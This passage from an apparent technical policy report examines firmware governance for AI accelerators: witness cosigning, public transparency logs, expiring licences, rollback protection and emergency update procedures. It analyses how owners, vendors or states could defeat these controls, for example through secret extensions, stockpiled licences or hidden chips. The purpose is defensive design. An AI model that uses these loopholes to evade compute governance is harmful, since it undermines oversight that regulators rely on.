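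The witnesses are arranged in a tree, and each one adds up the values from the branches below it, so the vendor doesn't have to contact thousands of machines directly. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them and the device leaves their keys out of *Y*. The device can therefore identify exactly who signed, which it can't do with FROST, and check whether those signers are enough. It could also require signatures from several regions of the world.

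Every witness must prove that it knows the secret key matching its public key. Otherwise, witness A could register *Y*<sub>A</sub> = *s*<sub>A</sub>*G* − *Y*<sub>B</sub>. Adding B's key would leave only *s*<sub>A</sub>*G*, so A could produce a signature that appeared to come from both.

Syta and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 33,825 simulated witnesses on 32 physical machines. They added a 200-millisecond round-trip delay between witnesses to imitate a worldwide network. With 8,192 witnesses, signing took slightly over two seconds on average and always under three. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The combined signature was typically less than 100 bytes when nearly all the witnesses took part.

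A chip vendor would not need thousands of witnesses, because ten in several countries would already make secret collusion hard. With only ten, it would be practical for each witness to sign separately, and the signatures could use ML-DSA instead of the elliptic curves that CoSi relies on. Ten ML-DSA signatures at the highest security level take up about 46 kilobytes.

#### Two images with one version number

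Witnesses can expose a targeted update even if they cannot read its code. Ford's example was a government order for Apple to sign an altered copy of iOS 11.2.1. The witnesses would see two different images with that version number, which should never happen, and security companies could compare them. If the government had Apple label the altered image "11.2.1.1" instead, the witnesses would know of a signed version that hardly any customers had received, which would also look suspicious.

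Witnesses could enforce a rule of one image per version number by refusing to sign a second image. But the vendor might show the two images to different witnesses, so the device has to require enough signatures that at least one honest witness would see both. A group of 3*f* + 1 witnesses can withstand *f* dishonest ones if the device requires 2*f* + 1 signatures. With ten witnesses, up to three could be dishonest, and the device would require seven signatures. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so at least one of the shared members would be honest. The vendor could still release updates with three witnesses offline.

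This rule does not catch a targeted change inside the standard release, such as a ShadowHammer-style list of chips allowed to skip the licence check.

#### An exception that would not suit governed chips

A manufacturer may worry that its witnesses will disappear or try to extort money by refusing to sign. For phones, Syta and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from half the witnesses for automatic updates, but few or none if the user unlocks the phone and starts the update by hand. This exception is sensible when the witness check protects the user, but on a governed accelerator it would let an owner install an unpublished update that removes the licence check. A chip designer would do better to appoint spare witnesses and provide a way to replace those that stop working.

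Witness cosigning has other drawbacks. The vendor must contact the witnesses each time it signs, though a delay of a few seconds hardly matters for firmware. The group also cannot be open to everyone, because an attacker could enrol many false witnesses. Somebody has to choose the witnesses, and whoever can change the list can defeat the system. The inventory of keys should include that power, alongside the power to change the list of signers.

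### CHAINIAC

In *CHAINIAC*, Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017) extended witness cosigning into a complete update system. Several developers must first sign a release. The witnesses then check those signatures, confirm that the release follows the latest one in the public log, and add it to the log under a collective signature. Even if an attacker coerced enough developers to sign, devices would reject the release until the witnesses had published it. Nikitin and colleagues expected this to protect developers too, because attackers who want secrecy would have less reason to coerce them.

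Checking that a binary matches its source requires reproducible builds, and in CHAINIAC some of the witnesses rebuild each release and compare the results. With more than 100 of these build verifiers, publishing a Debian Linux package took about five minutes on average, most of it spent on the builds. In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, Hof and Carle (2017) built a log that works with APT, a widely used Linux package manager, and can detect targeted backdoors without extra work for package maintainers.

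CHAINIAC also handles devices that have missed many updates. Its log is a "skipchain", in which each block links to both earlier and later blocks. The backward links are hashes of earlier blocks. The forward links must be signatures because the later blocks do not exist yet when the operator creates the earlier one. When a later block appears, the witnesses sign its hash and attach the signature to the earlier block. Some links skip many blocks, so an accelerator that went into storage at block 1 could verify block 1,000 by following perhaps 10 to 20 links instead of 999.

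The witnesses' own keys change through a similar chain. Each group of witnesses signs the next list of keys, so an old device can follow the signatures to the present group without a network connection. This would be useful for a chip with a working life of eight years, since some of its original witnesses will probably have closed or changed their keys before the chip is retired.

Finally, CHAINIAC's witnesses sign a timestamp for the latest release at least once an hour. A device can treat a lack of fresh timestamps as a sign that somebody may be hiding newer updates from it. But this only works if the device has a roughly accurate clock, and an accelerator may not have one that is protected from tampering by its owner.

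### Logs in use

Two of the largest technology companies now regularly use public logs of firmware and system software. As the table shows, none of the phones or servers listed refuses to start software that is missing from these logs.

| System | Who checks the log | What happens if software is missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's log of Pixel phone images | The phone's owner or a researcher | They can discover it, but the phone still runs it |
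| Google's log of its Android apps and system modules | Anyone with the published tools | They can discover it, but the phone still runs it |
| Apple's log of Private Cloud Compute software | The user's Apple device | The device sends no data to the server, which may still run the software |
| Public witness networks | Whoever chooses to require their signatures | Nothing, unless a device or service requires those signatures |

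#### Google's Pixel and Android logs

When a Pixel phone starts, Android Verified Boot checks that it still has the code Google officially released, according to Google's developer overview *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023). As a further safeguard, Google publishes a log that lists the build name of each factory image since the Pixel 6 and a hash representing its system software. The overview gives the example of an attacker who has signed a malicious image with Google's own key. Publishing to the log is separate from signing, so the image would be missing from the log, and an owner who checked would know not to trust the phone.

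Pixel owners have to check for themselves whether their phone's firmware is in the public log. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* tells the owner to connect the phone to a computer, read the build name and hash from it, and run a program that prints "OK" or "FAILURE". Google describes no mechanism for the phone to reject an unlogged image. Malicious firmware might also be able to report the hash of an official release, and Google offers a fuller procedure for people who want the highest confidence.

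For releases after 1 May 2026, Google extended this approach to its production Android apps and to updatable parts of the operating system. Google promises in *Evolving Verifiable Trust* that any "one-off" version will be detectable. This is again a promise of detection, and a phone would not have to refuse it.

#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's system comes closer to refusing unlogged software. Private Cloud Compute runs AI models on servers for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Before sending a request, the user's device asks the server for an attestation report and compares the measurements in it with a public log. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts its data only for servers whose software matches a logged release. A server running unlogged software could start up but would have no user data to work on.

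Attestation alone would not give users this assurance. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can verify that a machine runs the intended software, but not that the software is free of vulnerabilities or backdoors. Apple therefore also publishes the software images, including the unencrypted boot loader and security processor firmware, so that researchers can examine them.

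In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple applies the transparency guarantees to every component, from firmware to applications, and promises to publish all the binaries. Taken literally, that includes the GPUs' firmware, though Apple does not list it separately. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, identify the GPUs as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and say that Apple and Google built an open-source host system for outsiders to inspect. For components that could leak user data, Apple bases its checks on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware involved.

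Apple planned to phase in these protections over the summer of 2026. Apple alone still decides which software its devices will trust, so the log makes its decisions visible without giving anyone else a say in them. But the project shows that leading AI accelerators can operate under a public log. Private AI Compute, Google's comparable service on its own TPU chips, started with less outside checking. Google relied on an external auditor for the initial release and planned deeper independent verification for later.

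#### Public witness networks

A log operator can now ask outside organisations to act as witnesses. Each witness remembers the log's last checkpoint and signs the next one only if a consistency proof connects the two. This can prevent the operator from rewriting the log or showing different versions to different people. Unlike the witnesses in CoSi, who see each update, these witnesses never see the firmware, so other people, usually called monitors, have to read the entries and look for anything odd, such as two images with the same version number.

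Witness networks are still young. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes ArmoredWitness as the first sustainable network able to serve many logs, but a single Google team, TrustFabric, backed it. In spring 2026 TrustFabric was running development and staging witnesses, and Google said it was still preparing its production witness. Other organisations have joined. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its service is fairly likely to hit bugs because it runs the developers' newest code. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* promises to support its testing witness until December 2029 and lists an ML-DSA key for it, so signatures meant to resist quantum computers are already in use in these networks.

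A vendor should not make its chips depend on a staging service that may disappear. For accelerators that will run until 2035, the vendor would need contracts with several independent witnesses and a secure way to replace those witnesses.

### Applying this to AI chips

Phone makers built their logs to protect users, who benefit from checking them. On a governed accelerator, the log must also work when the owner doesn't want it to. The regulator could copy Apple's approach by refusing to renew a licence unless the chip's attestation report matches a logged release. This would catch an unpublished update that shortened the licence term or added hidden reporting. But if an update removes the licence check, the chip can run without renewal, and the owner no longer has to submit a report. The chip itself must therefore reject unlogged firmware.

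The check also has to be somewhere the firmware signer cannot easily change, and read-only start-up code is the safest place. If the check were in ordinary firmware, the vendor could publish one update that removed it and then keep every later update secret, so monitors would have only one chance to notice.

The log should cover more than firmware images. The designer should go through the inventory of keys and decide which other signed messages, such as debug-unlock commands and configuration files, a chip should accept only with proof of publication.

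#### Air-gapped data centres

An air-gapped chip can run the full check, because all the evidence can arrive on the same memory stick as the update. Besides the firmware and the approvers' signatures, the chip would need an inclusion proof of at most a few hundred bytes and a checkpoint signed by seven witnesses. With ML-DSA at its highest security level, the seven witness signatures would add about 32 kilobytes.

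The log guarantees that every update the chip accepts is public, but the chip cannot check whether the log has grown since somebody copied the files onto the stick. An owner could therefore keep supplying an old checkpoint, and the chip would not detect a newer release that fixed a flaw in the licence check.

#### Encrypted and proprietary firmware

A vendor can log an update without publishing its code by putting only a hash in the log. Outsiders would then know how many updates exist and when each one appeared, but not what they do. Each entry should therefore also give the version number and the intended chip models, and the chip should confirm that these match the file. Monitors could then investigate any entry for a version that no ordinary customer has received.

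A hash is of little use to investigators if nobody can produce the file it was computed from. The vendor could be required to deposit each image with the approvers, or with custodians in several countries, before the witnesses sign. In CHAINIAC, companies can show their source code to build verifiers who have signed non-disclosure agreements, and the same arrangement would suit accelerator firmware. The public would have to trust these reviewers about the content, but could check that the reviewers had received every update.

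Encrypting the firmware separately for each customer could create another loophole. The encrypted files would all have different hashes even when the code inside was identical, so a special version for one customer would not stand out. The log should therefore record the hash of the decrypted code, and the chip should check that hash after decrypting the file.

#### Security fixes that a vendor wants kept quiet

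Vendors have a good reason to delay publishing some updates. An attacker who compares the old and new firmware can often work out which flaw the vendor fixed, then attack chips that don't have the fix yet. Large data centres may take weeks to test and install an update, so immediate publication could put them at risk.

The vendor can log an update's hash immediately and publish the file later. Apple already does something similar with Private Cloud Compute, publishing software within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant software updates are available, if that is sooner. Because the hash commits the vendor to one particular file, the vendor could not sign a malicious update and later publish a harmless one in its place. If the vendor missed the deadline, anyone could see that the file was missing, and the regulator could treat this as a breach.

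With a delay, however, an abusive update would run on chips before the public could read it. The designer can reduce this risk by letting the approvers or confidential reviewers read every fix before it is installed. A vendor should also have to explain why a particular update needs the delay, since otherwise it might claim 90 days for every update.

### Exposing an abuse and preventing it

Logging an update lets the customer, journalists and other governments find out about it, but does not stop it. Suppose a government orders the vendor to cut one customer's licence term from three months to two weeks, and enough approvers agree. The witnesses would still sign the log's new checkpoint, the chips would install the update, and the customer would have to obtain new licences every two weeks.

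Publishing every signed update makes the most difference when the abuse depends on secrecy. A vendor under a secret order would have to tell the government that its chips accept only published firmware. The government could order the vendor to remove that requirement, but chips already in use would accept the change only through a published update. A log would do less to deter governments that act openly, as the FBI did in the Apple case. It would also do little to deter a smuggler who wants unlicensed chips to run in a country that won't prosecute. Stopping that smuggler requires approvers who refuse to sign the firmware.

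A waiting period could prevent some misuse of signing keys that the log would otherwise only expose. The chip could accept an update only after the update has been in the log for 14 days, which would give monitors time to object and customers time to go to court. A chip without a trustworthy clock could still enforce this if the witnesses dated each checkpoint they signed. The owner would supply one checkpoint that includes the update and a second dated at least 14 days later, with a consistency proof between them. But someone would need the power to cancel an update during the wait, and the wait would also delay fixes for flaws that attackers were already using.

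## Expiry, rollback and emergency updates

A waiting period sets the earliest date a chip may install an update. The designer must also decide whether to give firmware an expiry date, after which the chip stops working unless its owner has installed a newer version.

If firmware has no expiry date, owners choose which updates to install, and a new restriction binds only those who install it. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are good enough for a chip that only reports what it has done, but not for one that has to enforce the rules. A report identifies the rules the chip ran under, so the reader can reject an old version. An expiry date forces owners to keep up, but it also makes their chips depend on a steady supply of signatures. Signers can then shut the chips down by no longer signing updates, without special code or a remote command.

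The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a "stop" message, so Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) endorses this power and presents expiring licences as a pause button for AI development.

*RFC 9124*, which covers firmware updates for small connected devices, classes it as a threat if anyone except the owner or the owner's operator can change a device's behaviour without approval. It also advises that a device's last valid firmware should have no expiry date, in case the maker stops issuing updates. A governed accelerator with an update lifetime deliberately departs from both principles. Its designer should still plan for the vendor going out of business, perhaps by letting the approvers sign a final version that keeps the licence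 check but never expires.

### A three-month lifetime

Aarne and Petrie describe a simple arrangement for an international agreement:

1. All the approvers must sign any new firmware.
2. Each update states its own lifetime, for example three months. A clock on the device counts it down, and the device locks when the time runs out.
3. A smaller group, such as a majority of the approvers, can extend the lifetime of the current version.

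The first firmware versions might expire after a month, so that patches spread quickly. Lifetimes could grow as the firmware became more stable and shrink again if AI started to change faster than the rules.

A milder alternative to expiry is to have owners prove which firmware version they run and face retaliation if they fall behind. Without rollback protection, an owner could prove that the new version was installed and then go back to the old one. Rollback protection prevents this but gives states a reason to update last, because a state that waits until everyone else has installed the new rules is the only one still able to break them. An expiry date on the old firmware limits how long that state can wait.

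### When the approvers disagree

In the invented example below, new rules need signatures from all five states, A to E, but any three can extend the old rules. Each step uses a weakness or remedy that Aarne and Petrie describe.

- **1 March.** All five sign version 12, which limits the size of AI training runs and expires on 1 June.
- **April.** New evidence of danger leads A, B, C and D to propose version 13, with a lower limit. E refuses to sign it unless A shares some of its chip technology.
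- **20 May.** A, B and C extend version 12 to 1 September. The chips keep running, but under the old limit.
- **10 August.** E gives way, and all five sign version 13.
- **25 August.** A, B and C secretly sign another extension of version 12, to 1 December, and load it in a single data centre in A.

If the rules had not allowed extensions, every governed chip would have stopped on 1 June, and E could have demanded a lot in return for its signature. Carrying out the threat would normally hurt E as well, since its own chips would stop too. But if E had found a way to bypass the mechanism on its own chips, it could have let the deadline pass and disabled everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie consider this case especially dangerous.

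The extension in May removes that threat but leaves E's veto over new rules intact. It also makes the August deception possible, because the chips in A's data centre receive a valid extension and cannot detect that version 13 exists. A keeps training larger models while everyone else observes the lower limit.

#### Three remedies and a fourth

The most obvious remedy is to require more signatures for an extension. If *e* of *n* approvers must sign, any *e* of them can extend the old rules secretly, and any *n* − *e* + 1 can block an extension. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so each additional required signature means a secret extension takes one more approver and a shutdown takes one fewer. With five states as approvers and *e* = 3, a secret extension and a shutdown each take three states. With *e* = 4, a secret extension takes four states, but two can stop all the chips. Aarne and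 Petrie point out that in a group of three, even a bare majority rule lets two approvers extort the third.

Another remedy is for each state to prove through attestation which firmware version its chips run. This works for chips that inspectors know about, but a state could claim that some chips had gone missing in transit and run them in a secret data centre.

The approvers' signing equipment could also prevent conflicting approvals. Each approver would keep its private key in a secure processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting updates or extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and backups look like a serious difficulty. A second device holding a copy of the key may have no record of what the first has signed. Without a copy, an approver whose device breaks can no longer sign, and if changing the rules requires unanimous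 approval, nobody can then change them.

A transparency log would help here too. If chips accepted an extension only with proof that it had been published in the log, A, B and C could still sign one in August, but D and E would see it. The designer should therefore treat an extension as a signed update, even though it contains no code.

#### A real dispute over renewal

Ansari describes enforcement built into AI hardware as largely theoretical, so evidence of how states behave when a renewal is due has to come from other fields. The European Union's sanctions on Russia are a close comparison, because they used to expire every six months unless all member states agreed to renew them.

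In September 2026, France and Luxembourg wanted two businessmen, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, removed from the EU's Russia sanctions list, but Latvia strongly opposed this. The member states' envoys could not agree on a six-month renewal in time, so they postponed the expiry date by seven days (The Straits Times, *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal*, 2026). On the last day, they agreed to remove both men in return for sanctions that would run for 36 months (The Brussels Times, *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs*, 2026).

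The deadline gave two governments leverage that they would not have had over a permanent list. The short extension, like the May one described above, postponed the dispute without settling it. The longer term replaces six renewals with one, which leaves fewer occasions to bargain. Firmware approvers could also reduce bargaining by choosing longer lifetimes, but new rules would then take longer to reach reluctant owners. The comparison is imperfect because a lapse in the sanctions would have freed their targets, whereas a lapse in firmware stops everybody's chips. A government might therefore hesitate longer before carrying out a threat to block renewal.

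Some people may want every major state to have this veto. Aarne and Petrie give the argument that AI development could affect all of humanity, so it should go ahead only with every major state's consent. They think the veto would be more practical if it covered only chips for research and development. Chips that run finished models, particularly in critical systems, could fall back to limited rules instead of stopping.

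### Licences that carry a minimum version

An update lifetime applies to everyone who runs that version. Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, in which each operating licence names the lowest firmware version it will work with. The chip runs only while

time since last licence < licence length, and installed version ≥ minimum version in the licence.

When the approvers release version 13, the regulator starts writing "13" in new licences. An owner who still runs version 12 can finish the current licence but cannot use the next one. Both the licence and the firmware can be delivered offline, so the method also suits air-gapped data centres.

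This gives the licence signer more power than in Petrie's original offline-licensing design. The signer cannot write new rules, but it can decide when the approvers' latest rules take effect for each customer. It could also set a licence's minimum version to one that does not exist yet, which would stop a chip just as withholding the licence would. A chip should therefore reject any licence whose minimum is higher than the newest version in the public log, though it can only check against the copy of the log it has received.

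The signer can also attach conditions that are not in the firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making renewal depend on reports of a chip's activity or location, or on compliance with other limits. No approver has to sign such a condition, so the approvers may never have considered a new reporting demand that a customer objects to.

Location rules can create the same power without a licence. If a chip may run only after it has exchanged signals with a trusted server, the server's operator can disable the chip by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest hiding the chip's identity in these exchanges, or letting the chip use servers in several states. They concede that an operator might then refuse to answer any chip that stayed anonymous.

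#### How long a licence should last

Shorter licences reduce how long an owner can ignore a new version, but they create more work. The table assumes a data centre with 10,000 chips. It also assumes that each chip burns one fuse per licence, which is one of Petrie's ways to prevent owners from reusing licences.

| Licence length | Longest delay before a new minimum version binds | Licences per year for the data centre | Fuses per chip over eight years |
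|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 3.65 million | about 2,920 |
| 7 days | 7 days | about 521,000 | 418 |
| 30 days | 30 days | about 122,000 | 98 |
| 90 days | 90 days | about 41,000 | 33 |

Software can automate most of this on a connected site, but on an air-gapped one somebody may have to carry each batch in by hand. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets data into a network but not out. A diode would work for licences that the regulator can write without hearing from the chip, but not if each chip must first send out a random number or the regulator wants an attestation report before each renewal.

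The fuses may set a firmer limit on how often licences can be renewed. Petrie (2024) guessed in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, which would rule out daily licences and make weekly ones doubtful. In that design, a chip also loses the rest of its allowance when it loses power, so each restart uses up another licence. A chip without enough secure memory could instead ask the regulator for authorisation at each start, but a power cut would then leave thousands of chips waiting for replies at once.

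Very short licences also turn a communications failure into a shutdown. In a later paper, Petrie recommends that licences last long enough, perhaps a few days, for operators to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device.

Owners can weaken the system by stockpiling licences. If a regulator issued a year's supply in advance, the owner could ignore new firmware versions all year, because the saved licences carry the old minimum version. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. If a licence allows a set number of clock cycles, an owner can also save some by leaving the chip idle, so Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports.

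### Clocks and old releases

Rollback protection prevents a chip from installing older firmware but does not require it to install the newest version. If version 10 has a flaw that disables the licence check and version 11 repairs it, a chip still on version 9 can install version 10 at any time. Petrie warned that a flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before it.

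An expiry date closes this gap if the date is part of the signed file. Once version 10 has expired, no chip will accept it, whatever minimum version the chip has stored. A lifetime that starts when the owner installs the file is much weaker, because an owner could keep a copy of version 10 for five years and then get three months of use from it.

Fixed expiry dates need a clock that the owner cannot turn back. According to the RFC Editor's document, a device with a flawed time source may accept an old update as new. When the user is the attacker, the document suggests checking the time with a trusted server. An air-gapped accelerator can't do this directly. A dated checkpoint from the log's witnesses would help only a little, because the owner could keep presenting an old one. Without a protected clock, the designer must rely on counting cycles or on licences issued in response to a fresh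 random number.

The chip must also check the firmware's lifetime somewhere that the update cannot change. A bug that disables the firmware's licence check may also disable its expiry check. If read-only code or a separate processor counts the time and resets the chip when it runs out, even a badly flawed release will stop on schedule. An owner could evade a check made only at start-up by not restarting the chip.

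### Fixing a flaw in days

A serious flaw may need a fix within days, but approvers who read source code and rebuild each release could take weeks. The value of signing faster depends on who benefits from the flaw.

Suppose the vendor needs three days to write a fix, full approval takes 21 days, an emergency procedure would take two, and licences last 90 days. If the flaw lets outsiders steal a customer's data, the customer will install the fix at once, so the emergency procedure cuts the exposure from 24 days to five. If the flaw lets the owner exceed a limit on training, the owner will wait until the current licence runs out, so the longest possible exposure falls only from 114 days to 95. With weekly licences, it would fall from 31 days to 12. If the flaw lets chips run without any licence, some owners will never install the fix, however quickly the approvers sign it.

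A designer can speed up approval in three main ways. Each one gives somebody a power that the normal procedure was meant to withhold.

#### A fast lane for narrow changes

The chip could accept certain updates with fewer signatures. For the accelerator with five approvers, three of whom normally have to sign, these updates might need only two. One of the two signatures should come from the independent laboratory, so that the vendor could not issue such an update with only the operators' association or the US regulator. If the laboratory were closed or unwilling to sign, the vendor could still use the normal procedure.

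The main way to abuse emergency updates is to pass off a large change as a small one. A chip can't determine whether new code makes only a minor repair, so the limit has to depend on which firmware the update changes. Emergency updates could be allowed for memory or cooling firmware, for example, if the hardware prevented that firmware from accessing the licence counter, the regulator's key or the list of signers. Many security fixes could then be released quickly, but a fix to the licence check itself would still need full approval.

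#### A temporary signature

A broader procedure would let two approvers sign any fix, including one to the licence check, but the fix would expire after 14 days unless the full group ratified it.

Signers could avoid seeking full approval by signing a new emergency version every fourteen days. The chip can prevent this by accepting only one emergency version after each fully approved one. An emergency version could also do damage that its expiry would not undo, such as sending out confidential data, burning fuses or replacing the list of signers. While an emergency version is running, fixed hardware should at least block it from burning fuses or changing the list of signers.

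Rollback protection causes a problem when the 14 days end. If the emergency version raises the chip's stored minimum version, the chip can't return to the flawed version. But if the full group then refuses to ratify the fix, the chip has no firmware it can run, and the two emergency signers have shut it down. If the minimum stays where it was, the owner can refuse or remove the fix and keep exploiting the flaw. A reasonable compromise is to leave the minimum alone during the 14 days, have the regulator require the emergency version in new licences, and let the full group raise the minimum when it ratifies the fix. Owners with time left on an old licence could still delay installing the fix.

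#### Settings approved in advance

Petrie and Aarne's lower threshold for changing a setting within an agreed range could also help in emergencies. The full group could approve a firmware version with several switches, such as one to turn off a rarely needed interface and another to lower the speed of connections between chips. If researchers found a flaw in the interface, two approvers could switch it off within hours without having to review new code.

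This option is the hardest of the three to abuse because the chip can check every value against its range, but it can only handle problems that somebody foresaw. The emergency signers could also choose the harshest value for every setting at once. Ten on/off switches allow 1,024 combinations, and some might make a large cluster useless even though each switch seemed harmless alone. The full group should test the harshest combination before approving the ranges, and each emergency setting should return to normal after a fixed period.

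Switches and temporary signatures work well together. Approvers could first turn off the affected part, then release a temporarily signed fix if the customer can't do without that part, while the full group reviews a permanent version. Any general waiting period before installation would have to exempt emergency versions, which is another reason to keep them short-lived.

### Limits on future updates

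Forced updates let approvers impose rules that nobody imagined when the owner bought the chip, so a designer might want to prevent them from making some changes. The researcher David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEGs depended on such limits. Each set of rules would restrict later sets, so that no update could make chips report their location or activity to the authorities.

Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably not feasible for early versions. Somebody would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language precise enough for a chip to apply, then write an error-free, permanent layer of firmware to enforce them. Those able to set the rules might also decline to limit their own power.

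Simple numerical clauses look more practical. Fixed code could reject any licence term below 30 days or any emergency version that lasts longer than 14 days. The protected code would also have to include the counter, because new firmware could otherwise keep the 30-day term but run the counter at twice the normal speed.

#### A baseline that nobody can revoke

A baseline ruleset is a limited set of permissions that a chip falls back to when its firmware or licence expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset might allow any computation on a small cluster with only a narrow connection to the outside, as well as particular jobs that an authority has signed as safe, such as running one named AI model with its safeguards.

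With a baseline, chips whose renewal is withheld would slow down or lose some functions but not stop, which weakens every threat to withhold renewal. Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline could make extensions unnecessary and persuade states to accept majority votes on new rules. Major states would still be unlikely to accept an indefinite ban on advanced AI research. The level is also hard to set. Petrie and Aarne note that a high baseline leaves little to govern, while a very low one is nearly the same as having none.

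Permanently approving particular models is also risky, because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. If each state could sign jobs for its own chips, it could exempt itself from the common rules.

#### Rules that may only loosen

A rule that updates may only loosen restrictions would protect owners from any new restriction. Aarne and Petrie point out that making updates optional has much the same effect, since owners will install only what benefits them. Optional updates protect owners less if the vendor bundles a new restriction with a valuable speed improvement.

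Such a system has to start out strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious AI incident after which governments ban computations above a moderate size on new chips, then add exceptions for types of work that prove safe. If better algorithms later made smaller computations dangerous, nobody could lower the threshold.

Under a loosening-only rule, the approvers also could not reverse a mistake in the owner's favour. NVIDIA made such a mistake in 2021 with the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card it had designed to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at half speed so that more cards would go to other buyers. A test driver accidentally included internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. On a governed chip with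 expiry dates, such a release would stop working after a few months.

#### The price of a protected part

Approvers cannot repair anything they cannot change. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside of baselines and other restrictions on future rules, because a security flaw in the protected part could not be patched without the users' cooperation. Owners who benefit from the flaw have no reason to cooperate.

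A flaw in a baseline would be particularly easy to reach, because an owner could let the licences run out and every chip would drop to the baseline without any attack on the current firmware. If a baseline allowed clusters of up to 64 chips but the code that measures outside connections had a mistake, an owner could link 1,000 such clusters and use all 64,000 chips together. An irrevocable baseline also rules out, by design, the kind of override that let AMD repair its microcode check.

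Petrie and colleagues propose a more modest alternative called a binding commitment. Owners voluntarily place their chips under a rule for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early, and other parties can verify this. Participants would renew some time before the period ended, so the others would have warning if someone failed to renew. If a commitment lapses, the rule no longer applies and the chip keeps running. This prevents anyone from using the deadline to shut down somebody else's chips, but it also leaves no way to make an owner renew.

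A protected part could also have an end date. If a baseline were irrevocable for two years at a time, the approvers could correct it at each renewal. Owners' guarantee would then last two years instead of the life of the chip, and a flaw discovered on the first day could remain uncorrected for two years.
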